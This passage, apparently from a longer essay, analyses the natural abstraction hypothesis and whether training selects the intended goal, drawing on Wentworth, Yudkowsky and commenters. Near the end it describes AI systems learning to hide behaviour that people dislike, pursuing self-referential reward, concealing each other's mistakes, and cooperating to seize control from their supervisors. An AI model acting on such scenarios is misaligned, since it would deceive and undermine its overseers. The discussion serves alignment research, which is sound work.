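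A network that has to predict people may still form one concept for "what these people value". A reply to Wentworth illustrates this with shapes. Many civilisations would think of a sphere independently, and hardly any would think of the exact shape of a human body, but any civilisation that dealt with humans would soon have a shorthand for it. Human values could be like the shape of the body, and the intended goal would then have a short description, at least in networks that learn about people.

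It may be unclear what this shorthand refers to, though. In the comments on a later post by Wentworth, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), one reader compares people to a thermostat, which might "want" its sensor, the room, or the whole world to be at the set temperature. Nothing about the thermostat determines which. A far more intelligent system might find several equally good accounts of what people want. Wentworth's own doubts come mainly from how much values differ between cultures. He thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, though he isn't very confident of that either.

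### Well-formed rivals

A commenter on *Alignment By Default* raised what is probably the most serious problem for the second step. A system that predicts people extremely well will have a concept of what they value, but it will also have concepts of what people *say* they value, probably one for each of many groups. Feedback consists of what people say, so these concepts will usually fit the feedback better than the concept of human values does. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is the best match.

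Wentworth basically agreed, saying this is why he expects alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. He confirmed that his 10 to 20% estimate came from this problem. In another exchange he offered the partial defence that natural abstractions are usually well separated, so there may be few rivals very close to human values. He admitted that this claim isn't obvious and that he hadn't yet written up his reasons for it.

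A short common list of candidates may include the intended goal, which a network with alien concepts might be unable to represent at all. But the abilities that give a network a clear concept of human values also give it clear concepts of public opinion, good manners and the raters' approval. In the calculation above, a ready-made concept of the rating process closed the window.

Developers can train against some of these rivals. If a network might learn "what people on social media call ethical", careful raters can label cases where social media gets it wrong. They can't do this for "what the raters will approve", which fits any label they add. One reader suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say from the network, so that training would have to use the concept of what people value, but did not expect this to work.

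### If the system's concepts are not ours

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers what would happen if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false. Wentworth's best guess is that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis and expects an advanced AI's concepts to be alien to us, at least where it matters. Wentworth considers an extreme case in which human concepts can't be faithfully translated into the AI's.

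In that case training can't select the intended goal. It can't select following instructions either, because the system can't represent what the instructions mean. It can select *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, only if that concept is natural even for an alien mind. A system might care about keeping "humans" around, but something that takes fewer resources to maintain might fit its own concept of a human just as well. Researchers who looked inside it would find only rough correlations with ideas they recognised. Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world, and puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about concepts at 10 to 20%.

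If human concepts do translate, all these possibilities return, but training still has to select the right one. In his reply to the post, Yudkowsky doubts that current methods could reliably point an AI at what its builders intended, even if the AI had an adequate internal counterpart of it. He guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth lies there. Wentworth answered that they probably don't disagree much about this, since he doesn't expect such training to aim an AI reliably either. One of his hopes is "retargeting the search", in which researchers find the part of a system that sets its target and replace that target with a concept they have located elsewhere in the system. Training would then not have to select the goal, but the system would need a separate, replaceable target, and networks don't necessarily store their goals that way.

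The best-known defender of natural abstractions and one of his main critics both doubt that training would select the right concept even if the network had it.

#### Competence without human concepts

Some readers found the alien case hard to believe. They argued that an AI that could hold conversations and pass exams would surely understand human concepts and could use them when needed, much as a physicist can solve a mechanics problem without using relativity. Another reader argued that a system that didn't understand human concepts couldn't learn from human science either, so it would have to rediscover physics by slow experiment, giving people plenty of time to unplug it.

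Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, imagined a system that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. To pass an exam, it could calculate which marks on the paper would lead the examiner to award points, without using any concept in the question. Such a system could learn during training to produce whatever an overseer approves of. Once the overseer is gone, there is no actual response to predict, and the system has to extend its own concepts to judge whether a person would approve. One participant replied that developers would notice poor results on test data and correct them. The answer was that in the worrying cases nobody gives a verdict, so developers have nothing to compare the system's output with.

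No real computer could run this simulation. The reasoning in *Alignment By Default* implies that a system with limited capacity has to summarise, which pushes it towards natural abstractions. The example shows that competence doesn't logically require human concepts, not that real networks will lack them.

A participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* takes a position between Wentworth's and the extreme case. The participant expects powerful AIs to understand people very well but to think in other terms, because predicting the world much better than people do would require concepts that people don't have. The participant also expects very powerful AIs to arrive at similar ways of modelling the world, all of them different from ours. Separately trained systems would then share an ontology, and perhaps a short list of proxies, but the intended goal would not be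 on that list.

Today's evidence can't rule this out, because it comes from networks that are not far beyond people in most respects and that learned largely from pictures and text that people made. Another commenter thought that the features extracted from Claude and GPT-4 settled the question in Wentworth's favour, because most of them looked like familiar human ideas. The GPT-4 study's first author disagreed, calling the results weak evidence either way because features that look interpretable often don't match the human concept precisely. He added that a dictionary of 16 million features preserved only enough of GPT-4's ability to match a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

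#### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Yudkowsky's view is less extreme than the case Wentworth considered. He wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons in an AI. He expects human and AI concepts to differ more when they concern possible actions, and most when they are *reflective*, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is reflective because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it, while "apple" and "gluon" are not. He considers corrigibility and human values heavily reflective.

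One reply is that anything that predicts people well has to model things that depend on their minds, including what they find easy and what they value. About a year and a half after his post, Wentworth agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as a person does. He wrote that the concept might still be natural for predicting people, but that the AI would use it very differently.

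This restatement narrows the hypothesis considerably. Two systems can share a concept, in that both use it to predict people, while only one uses it to decide what to do. For example, a network might predict exactly which explanations people find easy and still write difficult ones.

### Shared concepts, opposed goals

Two chess players can evaluate the board using the same concepts, such as material advantage and king safety, and still want opposite results. Shared concepts can even make deception easier. If training punishes a behaviour only when people notice it, a system may learn that humans dislike the behaviour and use that knowledge to hide it.

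Defenders can accept all of this and still claim a benefit. A chess spectator who knows what a king is can work out from the moves which player is attacking it. Similarly, researchers who share a system's concepts are more likely to discover what it is pursuing, by watching it or examining its internal activity. This makes mistakes easier to find, which is valuable, though less so than making training select the right goal.

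#### Goals that prediction does not favour

Another objection is about where the concepts in a goal come from. Wentworth argues that most capable agents need natural abstractions whatever they want. If the players of a game learn how to win only near the end, they should spend the time before then gathering resources and information and building general tools, all of which requires a good model of the world. Agents with very different aims would therefore need many of the same concepts.

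But this argument covers only what is useful as a means. A final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, could involve a concept that is useful for nothing else. The category of kosher animals is an example, since a naturalist with no knowledge of Judaism would have little reason to group animals that way. An AI that predicts human behavior would still form the concept, because it affects what many people eat. People would have a harder time understanding an AI's final goal, because the goal might have no short description in human terms, and they may not be able to predict the AI well enough to work out what the goal is.

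Wentworth replies that people can pick up almost any natural abstraction once they need it. If an AI cared about certain molecular squiggles, a person who paid attention could learn to recognise them. His critic answers that finding a pattern in the world is easier than working out which pattern another mind is thinking of. The mind's concept may depend on layers of simpler concepts that the observer also lacks. A gas at equilibrium is a misleadingly easy case, since most real situations allow many natural summaries at many levels of detail.

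The experiments with coloured mazes favour the critic, though for a simpler reason. Few people would call the brightness of one colour channel a natural abstraction of a maze. Researchers understood that proxy easily once they found it, as Wentworth would predict, but finding it took many training runs in an environment far simpler than any a language model works in.

#### Goals that refer to their holder

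The goal "my reward" has the same description in every system but refers to something different in each. If every training run produced a system with this goal, the agreement rate would be 1 when goals are compared by description, even though no two systems would be aiming for the same outcome.

Suppose two systems must divide 10 units of reward. If the first receives x, the second receives

10 − x

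so any gain for one is a loss for the other. By contrast, two systems that both want as many coins as possible to exist, no matter who collects them, have no reason to compete. Each would gladly give up its own resources if the other could use them to make more coins. A measure of whether two runs learned the same proxy can therefore miss whether the systems would help or hinder each other.

The same problem affects human values. Much of what people want concerns themselves, such as feeling happy or having some control over their own futures. A network that learned these goals from human writing, with "my" now referring to the network, would pursue control over its own future. It would share the human concept exactly and could come into conflict with people because of it. The intended goal applies the same concept to people, so that the network aims for them to have control over their own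 futures.

Training may also leave open what "my" refers to in "my reward". A language model that earns reward for an answer could come to pursue reward for that answer, for the copy of the model that wrote it, or for all copies of the model. These goals lead to the same behaviour as long as no answer affects the reward of any other. They lead to different behaviour when copies work together and one can raise the others' reward by giving up its own. A single description can therefore cover several possible goals, and shared concepts give no reason to expect every training run to produce the same one.

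Conflict between systems might help their developers, who could reward one system for exposing another's mistakes. This would be much less reliable if the systems all wanted the same outcome, since one might conceal another's mistake if it served their common goal. But systems with selfish goals can also share interests. If people give each of two systems 2 units of reward, and together the systems could seize control of 10, an equal split would give them 5 each. They would still compete over how to divide the reward, but both would do better by cooperating against their supervisors.
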